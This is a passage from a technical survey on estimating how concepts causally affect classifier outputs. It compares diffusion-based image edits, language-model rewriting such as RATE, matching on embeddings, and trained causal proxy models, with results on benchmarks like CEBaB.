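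Only one of the two helpers has to be right. If the second helper is right, the first term averages to zero, and the model learns from suitable generated faces. If the probabilities are right, the two terms with ỹ cancel on average, leaving real smiling faces weighted to represent everyone.

DoubleGen scored 0.86 on a measure of distance from the intended set of faces, on which the ordinary model scores 1.00. When Luedtke and Fukumizu deliberately biased the second helper towards dark-haired faces, DoubleGen still scored 0.86, while a method that relied on that helper alone scored 1.90. However, DoubleGen can correct only for labelled attributes, and it generates new faces rather than editing existing ones.

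### Editing real images with diffusion models

Image generators have improved greatly since 2019. Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise in small steps, produce much more realistic pictures than the early VAEs. They can also edit a real photograph while leaving most of it unchanged, which can keep unlabelled concepts fixed as well, such as the pedestrians in a street.

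Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, use this approach to find out whether medical classifiers rely on the wrong features. For example, a classifier might diagnose an enlarged heart from the patient's pacemaker. Their method, FastDiME, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the X-ray.
2. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, shift the image towards one that a separate pacemaker detector would classify as having no pacemaker, with a penalty for straying from the original.
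3. From about halfway through, restore the original content wherever the image has barely changed.
4. Run the diagnostic classifier on the original and the edited X-ray.

They trained diagnostic classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the disease had the device, where 50% meant no correlation. They then removed the device from X-rays that showed it and added it to those that didn't. The table gives the effect of the device's presence in each group. The test sets were balanced, so the mean of the two effects estimates CaCE.

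| Device and disease | Diseased patients with device | Effect when removed | Effect when added | Mean | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.085 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
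| | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The estimates rise with the bias in the training data, as they should, though there are no true effects to compare them with. The signed mean is more informative here than the mean absolute change, which Weng and colleagues emphasise. For the pacemaker classifier with unbiased training data, the signed mean is almost zero while the mean absolute change is 0.12. Some of that 0.12 could be a real effect that differs between patients, and some could come from accidental changes to the rest of the X-ray.

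The effect of chest drains may be larger than the estimate in the table. The edits changed the pacemaker detector's output by an average of 0.76 but the drain detector's by only 0.22, so many drains probably remained partly visible when removed or appeared only faintly when added.

Weng and colleagues warn that their generator might also learn correlations from its training data and change signs of the disease along with the device. To reduce this risk, they trained the device detectors only on patients with the disease, so that the disease couldn't help identify the device. Limiting the edit to a small region helps too. Even so, some of their edits to smiles in celebrity photographs changed more than the smile.

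*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, 2022) notes that counterfactuals become harder to generate as confounding increases. More recent work still faces this problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that when a classifier relies on a misleading cue, a common type of edit changes hair colour, gender and makeup together, because it moves the image straight across the classifier's decision boundary, in a direction that mixes the correlated attributes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds training penalties that keep attributes apart, and gives as evidence that its generator can produce a woman with a beard.

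### Editors that take instructions in words

Many current image editors accept written instructions, so an analyst doesn't have to train a generator for each concept. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent tests which attributes a classifier relies on by writing the editing instructions itself.

These editors can also make unintended changes, so analysts check the edited images. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses the editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, for example to replace seagulls with pigeons. It then marks the region that should change and requires enough change inside it and very little outside.

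That check is less useful for a concept that is spread over the whole image or face. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edits the apparent sex of people in photographs. Its guidelines for checking the edits cover features such as facial hair, jawline and brow ridge, and whether the rest of the face stayed the same. The estimate covers only those features, so it leaves out clothes, for example.

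### OCCAM: removing whatever is in the picture

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automate the choice of concepts as well. Gemma 3, a model that handles both text and images, lists the concepts it sees in a photograph. The segmentation model SAM 3 finds the pixels that belong to each concept, and the inpainting model LaMa replaces them with plausible background. The score of a concept k is the fall in the classifier's confidence in its original prediction ŷ:

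s(x, k) = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x without k)

OCCAM only removes concepts, so the average of these scores covers only images that contain the concept and can differ from CaCE.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which finds concepts using the network's activations. They used the same photographs for both methods and removed the regions each had identified. With ResNet-50, an image classifier, removing one concept reduced confidence by an average of 47% for OCCAM and 44% for CE-FAM. The largest reduction per image averaged 94% for OCCAM and 84% for CE-FAM. OCCAM found usable regions in 99.6% of the images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

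They interpret larger reductions as better estimates of causal contribution, but a larger estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Removing more of the picture usually lowers the confidence more, and this comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the regions. There is also no known true effect to compare the estimates with.

As a set, the edited images differed very little from the originals, which makes widespread visual damage from the inpainting less likely. This comparison can't show that each edit removed only the intended concept.

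Another problem appears in one of their examples, where the concepts "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage" all had very large effects for a class of parrots, while "beak" and "eye" had small ones. Russo and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on high-level categories more than on details. But the first four names refer to the same bird, and removing its plumage removes most of it too. The five large effects may therefore all be the effect of removing the bird.

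### Asking a language model to rewrite a text

When the input is text, an analyst can ask a language model to write the counterfactual version. Gat and colleagues tell the model which concept to change, what its new value is, and which confounding concepts to hold fixed. The analyst can also specify in the prompt whether mediators may change.

One of their examples is the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing the service to positive gives "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Leaving out the decor would be a mistake, because it would also change what the review says about the ambiance.

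This method estimates CaCE for a change from c to c′ by rewriting each text that has c to have c′, and vice versa. For a text with neither value, such as a review that doesn't mention the service, it generates both versions. The average therefore covers the whole collection, unlike in OCCAM.

They tested the method on restaurant reviews, with human edits as the reference. They explained five models and averaged the error over three distance measures:

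| How the rewriter learned the task | Error with one rewrite | Error with ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, instructions and three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Averaging several rewrites helps because each is only one of the reviews the diner might have written. T5, a much smaller model than ChatGPT, did best, perhaps partly because it learned the habits of the same group of editors whose work served as the reference. In the same tests, rewriting came closer to the human edits than matching existing reviews did.

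Rewriting takes time and money, and its quality varies. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first finds the part of a response that shows the relevant feature, then asks for a change to that part. Two language models score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it makes the change and preserves everything else. These checks can catch bad rewrites, but they may miss small improvements that the rewriter makes to every text.

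### RATE: comparing a rewrite with another rewrite

Language models often correct spelling and improve style even when told to change only one thing. This matters a lot for reward models, which score the answers of other language models and are used to train those models, because they may score good style higher. To deal with this, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, rewrite every text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. They then compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's score.

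Suppose an attribute such as a friendly tone raises a reward model's score by 0.4, and the polish from rewriting adds 0.5. The first rewrite adds all of the polish, and the second leaves it unchanged.

| | Text that starts friendly | Text that starts unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| First rewrite | 3.1 (unfriendly) | 3.5 (friendly) |
| Second rewrite | 3.5 (friendly) | 3.1 (unfriendly) |
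| Estimate from one rewrite | 3.0 − 3.1 = −0.1 | 3.5 − 2.6 = 0.9 |
| Estimate from two rewrites | 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4 | 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4 |

With one rewrite, the polish makes the friendly tone look harmful in the first text (−0.1) and worth more than twice its true value in the second (0.9). The two errors cancel if half the texts are friendly, giving an average of 0.4, but the average falls to 0.10 if 80% are friendly. The average would also be wrong in a balanced collection if one group had more mistakes to correct than the other.

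Reber and colleagues prove that the two-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended features of a rewritten text, ξ, have the same distribution whichever way the attribute was changed. The second is that these features make a separate contribution to the reward:

R = R₁(attribute, fixed features) + R₂(ξ)

For a text that starts with the attribute, the estimate is then

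[R₁(1, z) + R₂(ξ₂)] − [R₁(0, z) + R₂(ξ₁)]

where z stands for the features that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ for the unintended features after the first and second rewrites. Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, the R₂ terms cancel on average, and the attribute's effect remains. The individual errors don't have to be equal.

The first assumption fails if each rewrite adds more polish. If the second rewrite added another 0.2, the friendly text would end at 3.7, and the estimate for that text would be 0.6. The second assumption fails if tone affects the reward more in well-written texts. RATE would then measure the effect of tone in polished texts, which could be larger than in the originals.

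Some rewrites also change whether a statement is true. In one of the sentiment examples from Reber and colleagues, the first rewrite turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it cannot do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite reversed the change. The two-rewrite estimate for this text is 0.070, but part of that may be a penalty for the error. Rewriting twice can't separate this penalty from the effect of sentiment, because the error appears only in the negative version.

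### Tests of RATE

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose attributes that should have no effect. In one experiment, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews. One of these reviews scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. The estimated effect of the vowel for this review is −2.0 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but 0 when the two rewrites are compared with each other.

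The same pattern held over the whole set. As the number of added errors increased, the estimates from a single rewrite and from a simple comparison of the two groups became more negative, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero.

Another experiment estimated how review length affects a sentiment classifier. It used reviews selected so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the simple comparison gave larger estimates of length's effect. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

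An estimator that always returned zero would pass both tests. Reber and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of helpfulness on a reward model, which should be positive. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant as they made helpful answers more complex on average, but they didn't know the effect's true size. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that RATE resists confounding than that it correctly estimates the size of a real effect.

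On widely used reward models, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from the simple comparison. Some of the "length bias" that people attribute to reward models may therefore come from longer answers being better in other ways. One of the models was designed to have less length bias than another, and RATE's estimates suggest that the improvement was smaller than it first appeared. The method is fairly cheap, at about $60 to rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice.

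### Would any other edit have done the same?

Cancelling the average error leaves the random error. A language model may change its answer after almost any edit, whatever the edit means. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer on 14.1% of them.

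They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. If d measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, the quantity to test for question i is

Δᵢ = d(original, concept edit) − d(original, paraphrase)

An average above zero means that the concept edit changes the answers more than rewording does. Yang and colleagues used this approach to re-examine a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, while about six would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

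This comparison matters most for measures that ignore direction, such as the share of changed answers, because random changes add up in them instead of cancelling. *VoirDire* (2026) describes a similar problem in measuring the biases of language models that judge texts. It uses squared differences between a text and its rewrite, so rewriting errors add terms that can obscure the features the judge responds to.

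CaCE keeps the sign of each change, so random changes tend to cancel over many inputs, and an effect can be real even if it is smaller than the typical change from a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues tested a model that predicts occupations from short biographies, using a regression that takes direction into account, and found a clear gender bias.

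## Estimation by matching existing inputs

An analyst with a large enough collection of photographs may not need to edit any of them. Given a photograph of a street with a car, the analyst can look for one of a similar street without a car and compare the classifier's scores. Statisticians call this matching. The matched photograph serves as an approximate counterfactual, like an edited one. It has no editing flaws, such as a half-erased car, but it shows a different street.

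Gat and colleagues write the search as

m(x) = the candidate x′ with C = c′ that has the highest similarity s(φ(x), φ(x′))

Here φ turns an input into a list of numbers, and s compares two such lists. The estimated individual effect is f(m(x)) − f(x), and its average over many inputs estimates CaCE.

The result depends on what counts as similar. If the analyst picks a candidate with C = c′ at random, the average difference equals ConExp, apart from sampling error. For the 1,000 street photographs, random matching would put the effect of cars at about 0.69 instead of 0.05.

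### Exact agreement on labelled concepts

The simplest rule requires a match to have the same value for every other labelled concept. This rule matches a photograph with a car and a bicycle to one with only a bicycle, and the mean scores of those two groups are 0.90 and 0.85. Averaging the differences over the whole collection gives 0.05, the same answer as the adjustment formula, and needs the same assumptions. Both methods are also limited by having few photographs of some kinds. The 450 photographs with both objects can be matched only to the 50 with just a bicycle, so each of those 50 is used about nine times.

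Abraham and colleagues use this rule as a baseline called Approx. They use a classifier to predict labels for the four aspects of a restaurant review, change the label of the aspect of interest, and pick a random original review with the resulting labels. Two reviews with identical labels can still differ greatly, since "food: positive" covers both a decent sandwich and an exceptional meal. These differences cancel out in an average over many reviews if they are unrelated to the concept, but they remain in the estimate for a single review.

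The estimated average effect can also have a large error when matched units agree on coarse labels. *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (2026) compares matching methods on data from the advertising company Criteo, where a randomized experiment supplies the true effect. Coarsened exact matching, which sorts each variable into bins and requires agreement on the bins, balanced the two groups best but had the largest error, about 0.088 against 0.067 to 0.072 for the others. The paper suggests two possible reasons, that the bins discard information and that dropping unmatched units changes the population.

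Requiring matched inputs to agree on every other concept also holds the mediators fixed, so the target is a direct effect. Toker and colleagues test a version of Approx that does this, accepting one mismatch if no exact match exists, but they compare its estimates with total effects. Some of the error they measure for this method may come from that difference rather than from bad matches.

### Propensity scores

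With many concepts, exact agreement becomes impossible. A common alternative is to match on a single number, the propensity score, which is the probability that an input has C = c′ given its other properties. In the street photographs, the propensity score for a car is 0.9 if there is a bicycle and 0.1 if there isn't, so matching on the score is the same as matching on whether there is a bicycle.

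Usually, though, very different inputs can have the same propensity score. A review that praises the food and criticises the decor may be as likely to praise the service as one that does the reverse. Over many matches these differences tend to balance, as they do in an experiment that assigns treatments at random. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that this is too low a standard, because other matching methods can imitate a better experiment, one that first groups similar units and then assigns treatments at random within each group. They also show that when the data are already well balanced, propensity score matching is close to random matching and makes the balance worse.

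Matching is especially bad for estimating an individual concept effect, because with only one input, the errors from mismatches can't cancel out.

Text adds another problem, because Gat and colleagues calculate the score from the whole review, including the words about service. A review with a rude waiter might have a 0.01 probability of good service. If the candidates score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60, the closest match is the one at 0.60. That review might praise the staff only very faintly or be mislabelled, and its opinion of the food could be anything. The rule therefore tends to select candidates that barely express the new concept value. This is probably why propensity matching did slightly worse than random matching in their tests, with an error of 0.70 against 0.66.

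Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, put a number on how badly such scores separate the two groups. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the concept from a representation of the text. For any α between 0 and 1/2,

share of texts with a score between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

This is because even the best guess about a text in that range is wrong with probability at least α. If R is 0.02, at most 20% of the texts can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

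Their remedy is to mask the words that define the concept, such as "loved" and "hated", before computing the representation. They warn against removing everything that predicts the concept, because confounders predict it too. In their simulations, masking reduced the bias of regression and weighting estimators. For matching, masking would produce a score that depends on the rest of the review, as a propensity score should.

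Earlier work on text had already stopped matching on the propensity score alone. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen match documents on both their topics and their probability of treatment. *On the Estimation of Treatment Effect with Text Covariates* proposes matching on a learned representation that filters out features which predict the treatment better than they predict the outcome. Stricter criteria can leave a small sample, however. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) replicated the Roberts procedure and was left with 879 posts from 628 users.

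### General text embeddings

A pretrained language model can turn any text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Gat and colleagues tried two such models, RoBERTa and a Sentence Transformer, and measured similarity by the cosine between embeddings. This requires labels only for the concept of interest.

An embedding of the whole review also reflects the service, which should differ between the matched reviews. For a complaint about a rude waiter, the closest review with good service may be a complaint about something else. Its rating would then be too low, and the effect of service would look too small.

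Fine-tuning the embedding to predict star ratings could make this worse. The closest candidates would tend to have the same predicted rating as the original review, which pushes the estimated effect towards zero whatever the true effect is. Gat and colleagues found that such an embedding did no better than random matching, but the same kind of embedding found the best matches in Toker and colleagues' synthetic benchmark.

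### An embedding trained for matching

Gat and colleagues therefore trained an embedding to disregard the concept being changed and respond to everything else. It needs separate training for each concept. Take the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and a change of service to positive. The training uses four sets of texts:

| Set | Example | Where the texts come from |
|---|---|---|
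| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | ChatGPT changes the service |
| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | Real reviews that agree on food, ambiance and noise |
| Wrong counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | ChatGPT changes another concept, here the ambiance |
| Wrong matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | Real reviews that disagree on at least one of the other concepts |

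Gat and colleagues use small classifiers to predict the concepts in each real review, then sort the reviews into valid and wrong matches based on those predictions. They also run the classifiers on ChatGPT's counterfactuals and discard any in which a concept other than the intended one seems to have changed.

The training objective is a contrastive loss. It compares a set P of texts that should be close to the review x with a set N that should be further away:

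L(x, P, N) = −ln [ Σ_P e^(s/τ) / (Σ_P e^(s/τ) + Σ_N e^(s/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between x and each text in the set, and τ is 0.1. Suppose each set contains one text. If the text in P has a similarity of 0.8 and the one in N has 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the embedding to reduce this loss, which pulls the text in P closer to x and pushes the text in N away.

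Four sets make six pairs, and the full objective adds up one loss for each pair. (The printed formula includes one pair twice and leaves out the comparison of valid with wrong matches, which looks like a slip.) Together the six losses enforce a ranking by similarity to the original review:

counterfactual > valid match > wrong counterfactual > wrong match

A wrong counterfactual shares almost all its words with the original, so a general embedding would rank it among the closest matches. The training moves it below real reviews that use different words but match on the concepts that matter.

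Counterfactuals come first because they also preserve style and length. Gat and colleagues explain that matching on style isn't necessary for an unbiased average effect if style is unrelated to the concepts. But it makes the estimate more precise, because a small set of candidates may happen to differ in style, such as by containing unusually long reviews, and length may affect the classifier's output.

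### Errors on restaurant reviews

They tested the matching methods on CEBaB, using half of its 1,463 original training reviews for training and the other half as candidate matches. They explained the predictions of DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, all fine-tuned to predict star ratings, and of two sizes of Llama 2 that received only instructions. Each of the four concepts can change in six ways, making 24 changes. The table shows the ICaCE error against human edits, averaged over the changes and the five models. The first three numeric columns show results for the three distance measures with one match.

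| How the match is chosen | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean, one match | Mean, ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity score | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Embedding fine-tuned on ratings | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| General embedding, Sentence Transformer | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| General embedding, RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
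| Exact agreement (Approx) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Trained embedding | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| No match: generated counterfactuals | 0.37–0.42 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.28–0.32 | 0.24–0.29 |

The trained embedding was the best matching method for all five models, but it reduced error by only about a fifth relative to random matching, while generated counterfactuals reduced it by more than half. The comparison somewhat favours generation, because the human editors also started from the original review and changed as little as possible. A match is a review by another diner about another meal, so it differs from the human edit in many ways even when it gives a reasonable estimate of the effect.

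ChatGPT's counterfactuals seem to have contributed little to the result. Gat and colleagues retrained the embedding without various parts of the objective, and with the ordinary candidates every version had an error between 0.51 and 0.53, including one trained only on real reviews. The counterfactuals mattered when the researchers deliberately added wrong ones to the candidates. The full version then had an error of 0.58, compared with 0.70 for a version trained without wrong counterfactuals. A collection of real reviews contains no such texts, so an analyst could probably skip generating counterfactuals. Human labels may be unnecessary too, since training with concept labels predicted by ChatGPT worked equally well.

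### When no good match exists

In another test, Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, and the trained embedding's error with a single match fell from 0.52 to 0.09. This isn't a fair comparison with generation, because the candidates now included the texts that defined the right answer, but it does show that the search works well. Choosing the reference text gives an error of zero, so if the embedding's other choices had the same average error as before, it found the reference about five times in six. Most of the 0.52 therefore comes from the lack of a close match among the original candidates.

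About 730 reviews are not many for matching, because four concepts with three values each have 81 combinations. That leaves nine reviews per combination on average, far fewer for unusual combinations, and none for some. When a combination has no reviews, exact matching returns no estimate, while matching by embedding still returns the closest candidate, however poor, and the analyst has to check the similarity to notice.

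Matches are worst where the concept rarely occurs without the features that usually accompany it. In the earlier example, only five of the 500 bicycle photographs lack a car, so those five must serve as matches for the other 495. If one of the five shows an unusually well-lit bicycle, it affects about 99 estimates. If the five also differ from the rest in some systematic way, perhaps because they show a park, all 495 estimates are biased. This is the overlap problem again, and a better measure of similarity can't solve it.

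Gat and colleagues created an extreme case in which every match for a tweet had to come from a tweet about a different subject, such as abortion or climate change. The concepts were the writer's apparent age, gender and job. With one match, random matching had an error of 0.70, general embeddings 0.64 and the trained embedding 0.62. Training the embedding reduced the error by only 0.02, compared with 0.07 on the restaurant reviews. Counterfactuals generated by ChatGPT had an error of about 0.40, but they may have resembled the reference texts more closely because GPT-4 wrote those texts.

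### How many matches to average

One match is a noisy stand-in, so the analyst can take the K most similar candidates and average their outputs. If the matches' errors are roughly independent, the expected squared error is about

b² + σ² / K

where σ is the random variation between matches and b is the average bias of the K matches. More matches reduce the second term. They also increase b, because each additional match is less similar to the original than the ones before it.

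Suppose σ is 0.4, and b is 0.02 for the best match, 0.05 for the best 20 and 0.30 for the best 500. The typical error is 0.40 with one match, 0.10 with 20 and 0.30 with 500. If the analyst uses every candidate, similarity no longer affects the estimate, and the average over all inputs is ConExp again.

This pattern appears in the experiments with DistilBERT, where the trained embedding's error was lowest with about 20 matches and returned to its single-match level only after 100. Gat and colleagues used ten matches in their main comparison, a number they describe as arbitrary. Using ten matches instead of one reduced every method's error, and the least accurate methods improved the most. Random matching's error fell from 0.66 to 0.54, almost as low as the trained embedding's error with one match, so much of the error with one match is noise.

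Gat and colleagues scored only effects on individual reviews, so we can't tell from the published errors how well each method would estimate CaCE. Averaging over hundreds of inputs already removes much of the noise, as long as the inputs don't all share the same few matches. It doesn't remove bias, so someone who wants CaCE has more reason to prefer a few close matches.

Another option is to give closer matches more weight. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes TextMatch, a method for estimating a scientific paper's influence on later papers. TextMatch combines similar papers into one synthetic counterfactual, weighting each by its cosine similarity. This weighting has little effect if the similarities are close together. For example, a match at 0.80 counts only 7% more than one at 0.75.

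### Speed and cost

Matching is much faster than generation. Gat and colleagues measured the time to explain 100 texts of 50 tokens each, a token being a word or part of one:

| Method | One text | 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained embedding | 0.03 s | 0.27 s |
| Exact agreement | 0.86 s | 1.95 s |
| T5, one rewrite each | 0.84 s | 84 s |
| ChatGPT, one rewrite each | 2.45 s | 245 s |

Matching by exact agreement is slower than matching by embedding because three classifiers first have to predict the other concepts. Using 100 matches instead of one adds no measurable time, whereas ChatGPT took 4.47 seconds to produce 100 rewrites of a single text.

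Matching also requires fewer runs of the explained model. The candidates stay the same, so the analyst can run the model on each one once and store the outputs. Every generated text needs a new run, which matters if the model is expensive to run or its owner limits the number of queries. But matching requires a labelled collection from the start, and the trained embedding has to be trained separately for each concept. For an audit of a few hundred reviews, rewriting is worth the four minutes it takes per hundred because it roughly halves the error. Speed matters more when explanations have to appear while a user waits, or when there are millions of texts.

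## Estimation with a second model that imitates the classifier

Rewriting and matching both need a new counterfactual input for every explanation. An analyst can instead train a second model, called a surrogate or proxy, to predict what the classifier would output if a concept changed. Explaining a review then takes one run of the proxy. The most accurate proxies still need counterfactuals as training data.

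### The S-learner: a regression on concept labels

The simplest proxy is the S-learner, which Abraham and colleagues adapted from research on how treatment effects vary between people. For restaurant reviews, it works as follows:

1. A classifier predicts the four aspect labels of each review.
2. A logistic regression learns to predict the explained model's output from those labels.
3. To explain a review, the analyst runs the regression on its labels, changes one label, runs it again and takes the difference.

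Estimating the effect with a second model that imitates the classifier requires no access to the classifier's weights, and it adjusts for the labelled concepts. On the street photographs, a regression on car and bicycle labels gives the correct effect of 0.05 for cars.

The S-learner loses any detail in the text that the labels leave out. Suppose one reviewer had decent pasta and a rude waiter, and another had the best meal of their life but a slightly slow waiter. Both reviews are labelled "food: positive, service: negative". If better service would raise the model's rating by 1.5 stars for the first review and 0.5 for the second, the S-learner might estimate 1.0 for both, which matches the average effect but is off by 0.5 stars for each review.

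On BERT, the S-learner's L2 error was 0.74, compared with 0.81 for picking one real review with the right labels. But it was worse at estimating the size of effects, with a norm difference of 0.54 against 0.44. This is probably because a regression predicts averages, and averaging effects that point in different directions makes the estimate smaller.

### Causal proxy models

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) replaced the regression with a network that takes the whole review as input. They initialized this proxy network, p, as a copy of the explained model f, then trained p further while keeping f fixed.

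The training data are pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ stands in for the review x with one aspect changed. Wu and colleagues used either 19,684 pairs based on human edits or 74,574 pairs of real reviews sampled by shared labels. The proxy must first learn to behave like f on ordinary reviews, which is the purpose of the imitation loss:

L_imitate = CE(f(x), p(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two models give the same probabilities. A second loss, which has two versions, trains the proxy to account for interventions.

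**The token version** adds a new token to the vocabulary for each intervention, such as "set service to positive". Four aspects with three values each make 12 tokens. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and the token for good service, the proxy has to predict f's output for the version with a friendly waiter:

L_token = CE(f(x̃), p(x, t))

The total loss is L_imitate + 3 · L_token. To explain a new review, the analyst appends the token t and calculates p(x, t) − f(x).

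**The hidden-state version** reserves a slot inside the network for each aspect. In BERT, each slot has 192 of the numbers that the tenth layer computes at the first token. During training, the proxy reads the review with the rude waiter, but its service slot is overwritten with the contents from another review, s, in which the service was good:

L_swap = CE(f(x̃), p(x with H_service copied from s))

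The two reviews can differ in every other respect. The proxy receives information about the change in service only through the copied slot, so it has to learn to store information about service there. A third loss trains a small network to predict each aspect's label from its slot. To explain a new review, the analyst copies the slot from any training review with the desired label.

The swapping loss is essential. Removing it raised the L2 error for BERT from 0.45 to 0.79, whereas removing the label-reading task raised it only to 0.47. Swapping the same slots in the original BERT, with no further training, gave an error of 0.80. The slots therefore show where the proxy stores a concept, which may not be where the original model stores it.

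### Results on four models

Wu and colleagues tested the proxies on CEBaB, using four models fine-tuned to predict star ratings. They also had GPT-3 rewrite each review after showing it a few example pairs like those in the proxies' training data. The table shows the L2 version of the ICaCE error, which is the distance between the estimated effects and those measured with human edits.

| Method | Pairs used | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
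|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner (best earlier method) | None | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| S-learner | Sampled | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | Sampled | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Proxy, token | Sampled | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Proxy, hidden states | Sampled | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| S-learner | Human-written | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | Human-written | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
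| Proxy, token | Human-written | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Proxy, hidden states | Human-written | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Both proxies beat the S-learner on every model. They benefit far more from human-written pairs than from sampled ones, while the S-learner hardly benefits from either. Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies succeed because they train explicitly on counterfactuals, not just because they have more data. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the S-learner is a regression with only four labels as input and would gain little from more data of any kind.

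The difference between the two kinds of pairs comes from how much of the original review x̃ keeps. In a sampled pair, x̃ is a random review with the right labels, so only x's labels help predict f(x̃). The best the proxy can do is predict roughly the average output for reviews with those labels, which is what averaging over every exact match would give. A human edit keeps most of the original review, so the proxy can learn how the effect depends on the rest of the text.

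The cosine distances make the proxies trained on sampled pairs look better than they are. For BERT, the token version scored 0.46, but an estimate from comparing each review with a random training review scored 0.53, better than the S-learner's 0.63. The random comparison does well because its estimate, f(random review) − f(x), shares the term −f(x) with the true effect, so the two tend to point in similar directions. This term cancels out of the L2 distance, where the random comparison scored 0.84.

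With human-written examples, GPT-3 did about as well as the proxies, and better on the LSTM, even though it was given only six pairs at a time. Rewriting about 4,000 reviews cost around $50, so even in 2022 a proxy offered little advantage for an audit of that size. A proxy, like matching, makes more sense when speed matters.

### Could the proxy replace the original model?

Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the model it imitates, because it can do the same task and also provide explanations of its own output. They tested these explanations by comparing the effects the proxy predicted with the actual changes in its output on the edited reviews. The table shows the results for proxies trained on human-written pairs. Macro-F1 measures how well each model predicts star ratings, and higher is better.

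| Model | Macro-F1: original | Token proxy | Hidden-state proxy | L2 error of token proxy: explaining original | Explaining itself | L2 error of hidden-state proxy: explaining original | Explaining itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
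| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

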